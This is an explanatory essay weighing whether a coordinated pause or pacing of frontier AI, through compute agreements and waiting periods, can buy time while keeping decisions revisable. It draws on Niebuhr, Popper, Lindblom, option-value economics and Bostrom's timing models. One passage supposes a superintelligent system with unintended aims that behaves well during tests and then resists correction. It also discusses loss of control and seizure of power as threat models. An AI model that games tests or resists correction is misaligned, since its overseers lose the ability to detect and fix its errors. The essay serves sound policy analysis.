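# Decisive action to keep AI decisions revisable: pauses, compute agreements and verification as a middle course

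## Political modesty, irreversible choices and the proposed middle course

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) call for an international agreement, centred on the United States and China, to halt or slow the most advanced AI development. They justify this very large step with a modest reason, that a delay would give people more time and leave them able to correct their mistakes later, whatever future they turn out to want. Detailed designs for such agreements include a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research organisation, and *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both would hold back superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task.

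People who doubt that anyone can foresee the results of policy tend to recommend small steps, which governments can reverse, while people who fear an irreversible disaster tend to recommend large steps, taken early. Both have a point, which creates a dilemma for AI policy. A treaty that halts a whole line of research before the evidence is complete is a very large step, and its designers will probably get important things wrong. But if a government takes only small steps until the evidence is complete, the mistake it meant to correct may by then be irreversible.

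### The case for small steps

The modern religious version of political modesty goes back to the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr. As a Christian realist, he expected self-interest and error in every human order and so distrusted plans for perfection. In *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness*, Niebuhr (1944) divided political actors into "children of darkness", who know no law beyond their own will and interest, and "children of light", who want to bring self-interest under some wider law. The children of light are better people but usually worse politicians, because they underestimate the force of self-interest in their enemies and in themselves. Niebuhr thought that some "corruption of inordinate self-love" remains at every level of human achievement, and that broader loyalties or purer ideals would not cure it.

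Niebuhr's pessimism about human justice led him to support democracy. Thinkers who share that pessimism often favor giving a ruler unchecked power to keep order, but Niebuhr pointed out that they forget to apply it to the ruler. If people are inclined to treat one another unjustly, power makes the inclination worse.

Niebuhr applied this conclusion to property. Liberals of his day trusted private owners, and Marxists trusted a socialised economy. Both overlooked that property is a form of power, which the managers of a nationalised industry hold just as shareholders do. Niebuhr offered no master plan to settle the dispute. A wise community, he wrote, will "walk warily and test the effect of each new adventure before further adventures", and democracy is "a method of finding proximate solutions for insoluble problems". The corresponding political aim is proximate justice, meaning partial,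 tolerable improvement rather than perfection.

One of Niebuhr's complaints against the Marxists applies directly to emergency measures of any kind. They foresaw a period of dictatorship after the revolution and described it as provisional. But he observed that they put no restraints on it, because they expected the need for coercion to fade once their cause had won everywhere.

Niebuhr also warned against inaction. *Discerning a Christian Realism for Today* (Lambert, 2004), a study of humility in Niebuhr's journalism, stresses his view that Christians incur guilt by failing to act for justice as well as by acting. Niebuhr learned this partly from his own mistake. As late as 1938 he opposed President Roosevelt's fairly small plan to rebuild American military strength. He concluded only after the Munich agreement and the Nazi-Soviet pact of 1939 that American power, though morally ambiguous,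 had become essential to the better cause. A Christian realist can therefore support a large and forceful step but must remain suspicious of the people who take it. Niebuhr extended that suspicion to hopes for a world community.

Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, gave similar advice without relying on theology. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasted "utopian engineering", which remakes society as a whole from a blueprint, with "piecemeal engineering", which changes one institution at a time to relieve a specific evil such as poverty or unemployment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces the contrast to his view of science as organised trial and error. Reformers can compare the results of changing one institution with what they expected, but if they change twenty at once, they cannot tell which change caused which effect.

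Popper argued that a large plan produces surprises that force the planners to improvise, which he called "unplanned planning". When people fail to behave as the blueprint requires, the planners try to change the people, which takes enormous power. That power becomes concentrated in a few people who do not welcome criticism, so the planners lose their best source of information about what is going wrong. For the same reason, Popper valued democracy chiefly as a regular way to remove bad rulers without bloodshed, and cared much less about whether the people can truly be said to rule.

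Popper's distinction between piecemeal and utopian planning is hard to apply while events are still unfolding. When he was writing his attack on utopian planning, he himself mistook the early Soviet experiments for piecemeal ones, though they were part of one of the century's largest utopian plans. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this partly to his sympathy with the revolution and partly to how little the outside world yet knew of its horrors. He later became a firm opponent of Soviet communism.

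*The Science of "Muddling Through"*, by the American political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959), takes the humbler case of an official who has to make policy on inflation. Under the textbook approach, which Lindblom calls the root method, she lists and ranks every value at stake, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the safety of small savings. She then lists every possible policy, from strict central control of the economy to the abolition of all public controls. She uses economic theory to predict how well each policy would serve each value, and picks the one that scores highest overall. Nobody can do this, because the inquiry into values and the calculation are both far too large.

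So officials do something else, which Lindblom called the branch method, or successive limited comparisons, and which others now call muddling through or incrementalism. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The official takes a simple goal, such as keeping prices level, and sets most other values aside for the moment.
2. She compares a few policies that differ only a little from one another.
3. She settles goals and means together, because she often discovers what she values only by choosing between actual policies.
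4. She counts a policy as good if the various analysts can agree on it, even where they disagree about what it is for.
5. She adopts it, watches the result, and starts again.

The University of Utah lecture notes *"Muddling Through"?* acknowledge that the official neglects important outcomes, alternatives and values. Lindblom replied that somebody else will look after them. As *Assessing incrementalism* summarises it, every important interest in a democracy has its watchdog, and policy emerges from the watchdogs' mutual adjustment. Davis, in *No. 94 Incrementalism (or muddling through)*, calls the resulting skill "skilful incompleteness".

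Acquisition Talk's *DoD should control R&D programs incrementally, not through lifecycle controls predicted up-front* (2020), a blog post against fixing the costs of American weapons programmes many years ahead, reprints the passage in which Lindblom explained why small steps avoid "serious lasting mistakes". The policymaker knows from earlier steps what similar steps are likely to do. She does not need to make big jumps, which would require predictions beyond anyone's knowledge. With each new step she can test the prediction behind the last one. She also "often can remedy a past error fairly quickly", more quickly than if she took large, infrequent steps.

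Later scholarship has supported Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning more than his remedy, incrementalism. According to *Incrementalism dead yet flourishing*, the evidence that individuals have limited powers of calculation and that conflicting preferences shape policy has grown stronger since 1959, while the argument for incrementalism has a mixed record. One can accept everything Lindblom wrote about planners' ignorance and still doubt that small steps are always the answer to it.

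### The condition behind the advice

Niebuhr, Popper and Lindblom all assume that people can notice errors in time and then repair them. A community can test one adventure before the next only if the first has a visible result. Popper's reformer needs an outcome she can interpret, and critics who are free to interpret it differently. Lindblom's official needs an error small enough to survive and a government that still has the power to reverse it. Lindblom wrote only that she can "often" remedy a past error, and his argument offers no guidance for cases in which she cannot.

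The advice also depends on the assumption that small steps have small effects. This is mostly true in tax or housing policy, but it may not hold in AI development, where a training run somewhat larger than the last one can look like another small step and still produce a system that behaves in a new way.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from training, a process that adjusts a huge set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on examples and tasks. Training and using a model both require compute, meaning specialised chips and the calculation done on them. Engineers measure that calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Developers cannot simply read what a model will do from its weights, so they find out largely by testing it. Alignment is the work of making a model's aims match the aims people intend it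 to have.

By December 2026, the strongest public models can carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Several of the largest technology companies are openly trying to build superintelligence.

Superintelligence could violate the condition if humans lost control of it. A sufficiently capable system with aims that nobody intended might recognise tests and behave well during them, then resist correction. Its developers would see no error while they could still fix it, so the ordinary cycle of release, complaint and repair would not reveal the problem until too late.

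A seizure of power would break the condition at a different point. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse an order. A small group in command of obedient superintelligent systems might need very few of them. People could see the mistake but would be unable to undo it. The result would be lock-in, a state that hardly anyone can change once society reaches it. The political system would permanently fail to meet Popper's minimal demand, that it let people get rid of bad rulers.

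The speed of AI progress alone might keep governments from correcting mistakes in time, even without a rebellious machine or a tyrant. As a hypothetical illustration, if some measure of what AI systems can do doubled every three months, a law that took a year to draft and pass would come into force when that measure was sixteen times its starting value. Even if lawmakers diagnosed each problem correctly, their remedies might arrive after newer problems had emerged. Lindblom's fourth reason for small steps, that mistakes can be repaired quickly, holds only if government can move at least as fast as what it governs.

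How likely any of this is remains disputed. AI companies have so far muddled through, releasing models one after another and learning from the failures of each. Sceptics can also draw on a sharper argument from Popper. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, knowledge shapes the course of society, and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow, so nobody can predict the course of society. This should lower confidence in dated forecasts of catastrophe, but it should equally lower confidence that clear warnings will arrive while there is still time to use them, as most defenders of small steps need to assume. Such uncertainty does not show that a halt is wise, but it does remove the grounds for treating muddling through as the safe default.

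### A waystation in place of a destination

In *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill tries to describe an aim that makes sense despite this uncertainty. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence, published the essay in January 2026. MacAskill rejects utopianism, by which he means working out an ideal end-state for society and steering towards it. Generation after generation has felt sure that it knew what a perfect society looked like, and later generations have found its picture obviously wrong. People now living should expect their descendants to judge their designs the same way.

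MacAskill also rejects the piecemeal alternative, which he credits to Popper and to the futurist Kevin Kelly, who called it "protopianism". He writes that the speed and scale of the change mean "we can't just muddle through". Many huge problems will arrive together during the transition, and someone will have to rank them. For example, society will have to decide whether to accelerate AI to cure disease and create abundance, or slow it down and invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. MacAskill argues that solving the most urgent problem next does not settle that choice, and may tempt people to take short-term gains at the expense of the long term.

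This is a little unfair to Popper, who did have a rule for ranking problems: public policy should reduce suffering before it tries to increase happiness, partly because people agree far more readily about misery than about happiness. But disease is on his list of evils to fight, so the rule gives a strong reason to hurry towards any technology that might cure it. War is on the list too. The rule ranks known, present miseries, so it is hard to apply to an action that relieves one of them but has some unknown probability of ruling out every later choice.

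MacAskill proposes viatopia, a halfway condition in which society is "on track for a near-best future" without yet having to know what that future will look like. He compares it to high ground for lost travellers, who do not know which way to go but know they will see better from up there. He draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who described "primary goods" that rational people want whatever else they want. A society might also want certain things whatever its destination, such as scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. MacAskill adds that, to steer well, people should be able to reflect on their values, better arguments should tend to win, and a wide variety of futures should remain possible. One version of viatopia is the "long reflection", a stable period of debate about how to live that he and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted.

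One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected to the word "we", arguing that most people cannot or will not hold such a discussion, so the hope that "we" might reach a useful consensus is "an intellectual utopianism in itself". Another wanted MacAskill to go further and aim for viatopia "all the way down", so that society would never treat any answer about how to live as final. The worry behind that suggestion is reasonable, because a society that kept its options open for centuries could still be making a mistake when it finally committed itself to one vision.

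The essay leaves open whether society should speed up or slow down, and it does not recommend a pause. It is useful for the middle course because MacAskill shows that a person can want something large and definite for society without claiming to know how history should end. It is harder to say whether a treaty can be designed this way. MacAskill's provisional list hints at the difficulty, since it includes enough stability that viatopian institutions "cannot be easily overturned".

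### What has to stay revisable

A decision is revisable if people can later detect a mistake in it and, in practice, undo or change it without unbearable difficulty or harm. A legal right to reverse the decision isn't enough. For example, a clause that permits withdrawal from a treaty adds little if withdrawal would start a war. Because the difficulty and harm of reversal vary, revisability is a matter of degree. No one can unpublish an algorithm, but a government may still be able to limit access to the chips that run it.

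The idea fits with Lindblom's. The University of Utah notes already advise policymakers to expand their future options and build review dates into a programme. For AI, however, the word covers three separate things, and a policy can protect one while damaging another.

*Revisability of AI development* is the ability to stop, withdraw or redirect AI systems if they prove dangerous, and to resume work if a restriction proves unnecessary. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own machines, but it cannot recall a model whose weights other people have downloaded.

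*Revisability of the agreement* is the ability of the parties, and of the people they govern, to amend, loosen or end the restrictions. It depends on who has a vote, who holds the evidence, and whether the inspectors and enforcers would stop work if told to.

*Revisability of society's long-term direction* is the ability of later generations to change who holds power, which values their institutions serve and what they do with their technology.

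The claim that a policy preserves revisability is incomplete unless it specifies what stays revisable and who can revise it. An irrevocable ban might keep dangerous AI projects in check permanently, but it would give up the ability to revise the agreement, along with every benefit that safe systems might have brought. An agreement that any party could leave at a day's notice would be easy to revise but might protect almost nothing, since the first departure could restart the race. Two governments might keep both the technology and the treaty adjustable for themselves, while their own citizens and all other countries lost their say over the long-term direction.

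### The middle course as an argument

With these terms in place, the case for the middle course runs like this:

1. No one now knows enough to choose society's long-term future, and no one is trustworthy enough to impose it.
2. Small, corrected steps are the right response to such ignorance where errors show themselves in time and people can repair them.
3. A competitive rush to superintelligence carries a serious risk of errors that fail this condition, through loss of control, a permanent seizure of power, or change too fast for institutions to follow.
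4. Companies and states that hold back alone may simply lose ground to rivals, so only a large, coordinated step, taken before the evidence is complete, can reliably restore the condition.
5. Governments can design that step so that it buys usable time, so that each party can check the others, and so that people can later amend or end it without handing anyone lasting control.
6. The expected cost of the step, including the benefits of AI that it delays and the abuses it makes possible, is smaller than the expected cost of the errors it prevents.
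7. Governments should therefore take the step, and should use the time to improve later decisions, leaving the choice of a final destination to others.

The first two premises come from the tradition of modesty, and the third explains why that tradition's usual advice may fail. The fifth raises most of the political difficulty. If it is false, someone can accept all the other premises about ignorance and danger and still reject the treaty, because the treaty would be a second irreversible choice.

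Critics who raise the relabelling objection reject the claim that the middle course is politically modest. They argue that to hold back superintelligence everywhere, a few governments must decide in advance which research the world may do, count and watch its most important chips, punish those who refuse, and judge when the danger has passed. *The Politics of Democracy* quotes Popper's warning that a blueprint for society as a whole "demands a strong centralized rule of a few", and the critics think this plan is such a blueprint. Its proponents call it temporary, but the Marxists also called their dictatorship provisional. Its proponents say that it leaves every future open, but it rules out AI arriving soon, and some of the people who needed that will die before anyone revises the decision. The critics conclude that "preserving revisability" is a modest name for an ambitious design, imposed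 before the people who must live under it could test it.

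## When a costly step to keep options open is worth taking

Economists developed a way to value keeping a choice open by studying land use. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still dam it next year, but once it has flooded the valley, it cannot get the old one back. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, writing in the same year, showed that when nobody can undo one of the choices and better information will arrive later, the reversible choice deserves a premium that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Economists call this the irreversibility effect, and the premium is the option value of waiting.

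### The logic in two periods

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the simplest version. A landowner can develop a tract now, or wait and decide again later. Let d = 1 if she develops now and d = 0 if she waits, and let B₁(d) be her first-period benefit. Her second-period benefit depends on an unknown, θ, which she learns just before that period begins. It is B₂(1, θ) if the land is developed by then and B₂(0, θ) if it is still wild. E is the expected value, the average over all possibilities weighted by their probabilities.

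If she develops now, she can expect:

V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

If she waits, she can choose the better use of the land once she knows θ:

V(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

Now suppose she ignores the fact that she will learn something, and simply compares averages. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts have done this, himself included. Waiting then appears to be worth only:

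V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The option value is the difference V(0) − V*(0). It is never negative, because picking the best action in each situation does at least as well as picking one action for all of them.

An owner who cares only about average outcomes, not risk, still gains from waiting. But Fisher points out that the option to postpone and the information she will learn have value only together, because she must still be free to act on what she learns. A positive option value also does not prove that she should wait, since she may give up more than that in the first period.

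### A worked example

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that developers could build superintelligence now, that it would be safe with probability 0.8, and that it would then bring a gain of 100. With probability 0.2 it would be disastrous and bring a loss of 300. Building now is worth:

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

This is more than zero, so someone who had to choose today between building and never building would build. But suppose governments can also hold for one period, at a cost of 10. If holding reveals the truth, they build only in the safe case:

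0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 − 10 = 70

Holding gives up only 10 to gain an option value of 60. If governments learn nothing, however, they face the same gamble one period later, and holding is worth 20 − 10 = 10, less than the 20 from building at once. The break-even point is fairly low. If holding has a one-in-six chance of revealing the truth, and governments otherwise learn nothing, it is worth exactly as much as building now.

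An agreement to hold may also break down before anyone has learned the truth. Suppose that developers then rush, and that the risk of disaster rises to 0.3. Building is now worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. They build anyway, because each expects a rival to do so first. If breakdown has probability h, and holding otherwise reveals the truth, holding is worth:

(1 − h) × 80 + h × (−20) − 10 = 70 − 100h

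Holding is worth 45 at h = 0.25 and 20 at h = 0.5, the same as building now. Above 0.5, holding is worse than building now. The damage from a breakdown matters as much as its likelihood. If a breakdown only returned everyone to the original gamble, holding would remain the better choice until h reached five in six.

A costly hold makes sense if people learn from it, if they can bear the cost, and if breakdown is either unlikely or fairly harmless. They don't have to agree about the danger. If the other numbers stay the same, people are certain to learn the truth, and the hold can't break down, then holding is best when the probability of disaster is between about 3 and 90 percent. Below that range people should build right away, and above it they should give up the project without waiting to learn more. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 60 percent could therefore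 sign the same agreement. But if the chance of learning the truth falls to one in six, the range shrinks to between 20 and 40 percent, and neither of them should sign.

Whether people learn anything from a pause depends partly on what it forbids. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that people learn about both by waiting and by developing it further. Developing it is risky because nobody can reverse it, but people are impatient, so waiting has a drawback too. Koh and Sanguanmoo favour an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the pace of development that changes over time, because it works well even when the regulator doesn't know how a firm learns or what it wants. They judge the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on "giant AI experiments" premature in hindsight because, they write, more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them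 has taught people a great deal.

How a gamble turned out is weak evidence of whether it was a good one. In the example above, building turns out well four times in five, and holding is still the better bet. But their more general point is a serious objection to the middle course. If the most informative evidence about advanced systems comes from building them, an agreement that forbids this also cuts off some of the information that was supposed to justify waiting.

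### Precautions can be irreversible too

In the land example, waiting is the choice that people can reverse. In climate policy, where economists took up the theory next, precaution also has permanent costs. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes two kinds of irreversibility that "work in opposite directions". Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, which is a reason to act early. But a power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the smoke turns out to do little harm. This unrecoverable spending, called a sunk cost, is a reason to wait.

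In Pindyck's basic model, the cost of the policy is entirely sunk and the harm from a unit of pollution changes unpredictably. An ordinary cost-benefit test gives the level of harm at which the policy's benefits equal its cost. Pindyck finds that a government should wait until harm reaches that level multiplied by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. Greater uncertainty therefore raises the threshold, so in this model it is a reason for less precaution. For example, with a discount rate of 4 percent a year, no trend in the harm and a yearly volatility of 20 percent, γ equals 2, and the harm must be twice the ordinary threshold before the government acts.

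*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) studies the tension between two reasons for restraint. Society may want to emit less today to avoid lasting damage, or to invest less in pollution control in case the equipment proves a waste. According to Pindyck's summary of Kolstad's models, if precaution involves no sunk cost, faster learning means that society should pollute less now, as Arrow and Fisher would expect. If the cost is even partly sunk, faster learning can justify polluting either more or less now.

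The irreversibility effect can also fail for reasons unrelated to sunk equipment. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein worked out some general conditions under which the effect holds, and others under which its opposite does. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither set. In the working-paper version, they also added uncertainty and learning to an empirical climate model. For most of the values they tried, the prospect of better information was a reason to cut emissions less now. A plausible explanation is that people who expect to learn more can plan to cut harder later if the news is bad, so they need less insurance today. That reasoning depends on their being able to catch up later, which people who fear a loss of control over AI doubt.

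Economists still disagree about how often the effect fails. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, take it as established for all-or-nothing choices, even when waiting has a cost. They argue that it also holds widely for choices of degree, and that the real exceptions are special cases. The classic result therefore applies more directly to a ban on a certain kind of AI training, which is close to an all-or-nothing choice, than to the pace of a slowdown, which is a matter of degree.

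An AI agreement would cause losses that can't be recovered. Chip factories would stand idle, and skilled researchers would leave for other work. The public might also lose patience, since voters who sat through a pause that seemed pointless might refuse a second one when it mattered. The hold could also become permanent. Suppose, in the worked example, that this happens with probability k and nobody ever receives the gain of 100. Holding is then worth 80 × (1 − k) − 10, which equals the value of building now when k is about 0.63. That leaves a comfortable margin if permanence is the only risk, but a realistic agreement would also risk breaking down.

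### People who die while others wait

The worst permanent harm from delay is that people die during it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the 170,000 people who die every day, about 62 million a year. Superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a patient whose heart disease will otherwise kill him, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

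His calculations take what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which counts the interests of people who exist now and leaves out future generations. The first calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as:

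(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. The limit is so high almost entirely because of the assumed 1,400 years. If success brought only 20 extra years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

The middle course proposes a delay, however, so Bostrom's model of timing is more relevant. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe if people launched today. Safety work reduces that risk by a fixed fraction g each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate r = −ln(1 − g). The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the launch comes at time t, the expected remaining years of life are:

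E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term counts the years that people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the long life that follows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best launch date:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. These are some of the delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports:

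| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are most worth taking when the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. A short delay is enough if safety improves very fast, and if it improves very slowly, people die during the wait for little added safety.

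The best time to launch depends on how people value years of life, even when the AI risk is the same. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people discount the future by 3 percent a year, the best delay is 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay is zero again. If, in addition, each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before, the best delay is 4.4 years.

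Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary. He expects it to jump once researchers have a system ready for deployment, because they can study that system and use it to help them, and then to slow again as they run out of easy problems. In one scenario, such a system is five years away, and risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best policy is to pause for 1.3 years once the system exists. If decision-makers could also speed up the earlier stage, the best policy would be to do so, still pause before deployment, and launch 3.7 years ahead of the default date.

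Waiting helps in these models only because safety work lowers the risk at a known rate. Nobody learns anything, so this is not option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense. Bostrom adds learning in a further version, where researchers do not know how dangerous the system is and test it periodically. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years but slightly raises the risk. The overall gains are below 4 percent, which Bostrom attributes partly to the infrequent and rather insensitive tests he assumed. He also notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

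This gives the middle course limited support. In Bostrom's models, the best choice is often a deliberate pause, but a late one that lasts months or a few years. A long halt that began well before dangerous systems existed would mostly add the less productive sort of time. Whether an agreement signed now would be early or late depends on how close superintelligence is, which experts dispute. Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire, from secret projects to a permanent ban, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

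Some readers thought the public would overlook this caution. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. On the forum LessWrong, one critic expected people to quote the paper loosely in favour of speed, although its calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Someone replied in defence that the person-affecting view is one component of a more plausible ethics and is worth examining alone before anyone combines it with the rest.

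### What the formulas cannot settle

All these calculations need probabilities, which nobody can measure for superintelligence. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on the analysis of AI risk, distinguishes two problems. Under what economists call Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Under "radical uncertainty", they cannot even complete the list. A drug regulator worried about liver damage is at least dealing with a known kind of harm. The worked example also assumes a single, known disaster, so it does not account for radical uncertainty.

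Whether people who know this little should be cautious depends on what they are trying to achieve. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies rules that cap the monthly risk of catastrophe, and stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is. A developer can stay under the cap with little delay if the research is productive, but may have to wait years if it is weak. In Bostrom's basic model, very slow safety progress is usually a reason to launch sooner, because waiting achieves so little. The advice differs because Gan's regulator has promised to limit the danger, while Bostrom's planner wants to maximise the expected years of life, and further evidence about AI would not settle which aim is right.

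The formulas also add up gains and losses as if they all fell on one person. Fisher's landowner is present in both periods, but a patient with a year to live, who might have been cured without a five-year pause, has no second period in which to use the options it preserves. Bostrom accepts that interests conflict here. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, while people who are young and comfortable lose less by waiting. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, the best launch date is generally earlier.

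Counting future generations strengthens the case for delay, because their whole existence may depend on avoiding a catastrophe and they lose very little from a delay of some years. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) asked what risk would be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and was surprised that it could be as high as a few percent. He added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles. The gap between a few percent and Bostrom's 97 percent comes partly from different assumptions about technology, but a good deal of it comes from whose interests are counted.

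## How pauses and compute limits buy time

A pause stops specified AI development for a time, while a slowdown lets it continue at a limited pace. Larsen and Dean argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that slowing AI development requires either reducing an input, such as chips or researchers' labour, or imposing a safeguard that makes developers use their inputs less efficiently. Most proposals focus on chips.

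### Why the limits fall on chips

AI systems improve because developers use more computation and find better algorithms. Algorithms are hard to control, since a researcher can memorize one and take it elsewhere. Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods, and training a leading model takes thousands of them, in buildings that use enough electricity for outsiders to notice. Inspectors can count the chips, regulators can set a limit in FLOP, and governments can stop shipments. Governments also have few suppliers to watch. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips.

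The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) depends on AI chips being expensive, specialised and needed in large numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that these facts make limits on training practical to verify.

Controlling chips gives governments much less power over a model that already exists, because inference, the use of a finished model, can happen on scattered machines with many owners. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. If such a system existed, or if a model could do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control how people used finished models, which would take more invasive measures.

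### A wait before each model helps build the next

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". "Automated" refers to recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to build better models, which then help build still better ones. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) starts from the letter's request.

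Many people who liked the letter did not want a pause. One reader quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine, or at least being able to turn it off. Another sympathised but had no idea how anyone would measure the speed limit. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks this vagueness is the main obstacle, because opponents attack things that supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive.

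Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, joined the call in September. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

In November Amodei turned the idea into an outline for legislation. The five principles of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) are roughly these:

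1. Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and they publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or an internal use that presents an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with about the same access as employees.
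4. After training a much more capable model, a company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. Once models reach certain levels of capability, the government blocks further training or deployment unless safety and security have improved to match.

Everything else could continue, including sales of existing models and AI research with older ones. As Parekh notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely.

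As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will use the model for safety and security work but not for research on making later models more capable. It has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Constantin reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security. Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

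These steps gain little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates their effect using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. If every company observed a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. A 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

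The delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If, for example, research with the older model goes nine-tenths as fast, a sixty-day wait sets progress back six days. These losses add up slowly over successive models.

Amodei called the six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial", and commercially it may be, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's researchers keep finding better methods during the delay and can apply them all when training starts. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September proposal to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing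 from 90 km/h to 50. After the November essay, he revised the slower speed to 85 km/h.

### Shifting compute away from research

The AI Futures Project's August proposals go further. They cover only American companies. The US government would enforce them and could begin with the simplest, a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those that companies keep to themselves. One way to impose the ban is to make companies use all their compute for inference for outside customers. The public would keep its existing AI tools, and the companies would keep their revenue but could not train new frontier models. Companies might prepare by generating training data in advance, and their engineers could still make inference more efficient, so the group regards this option as a stopgap.

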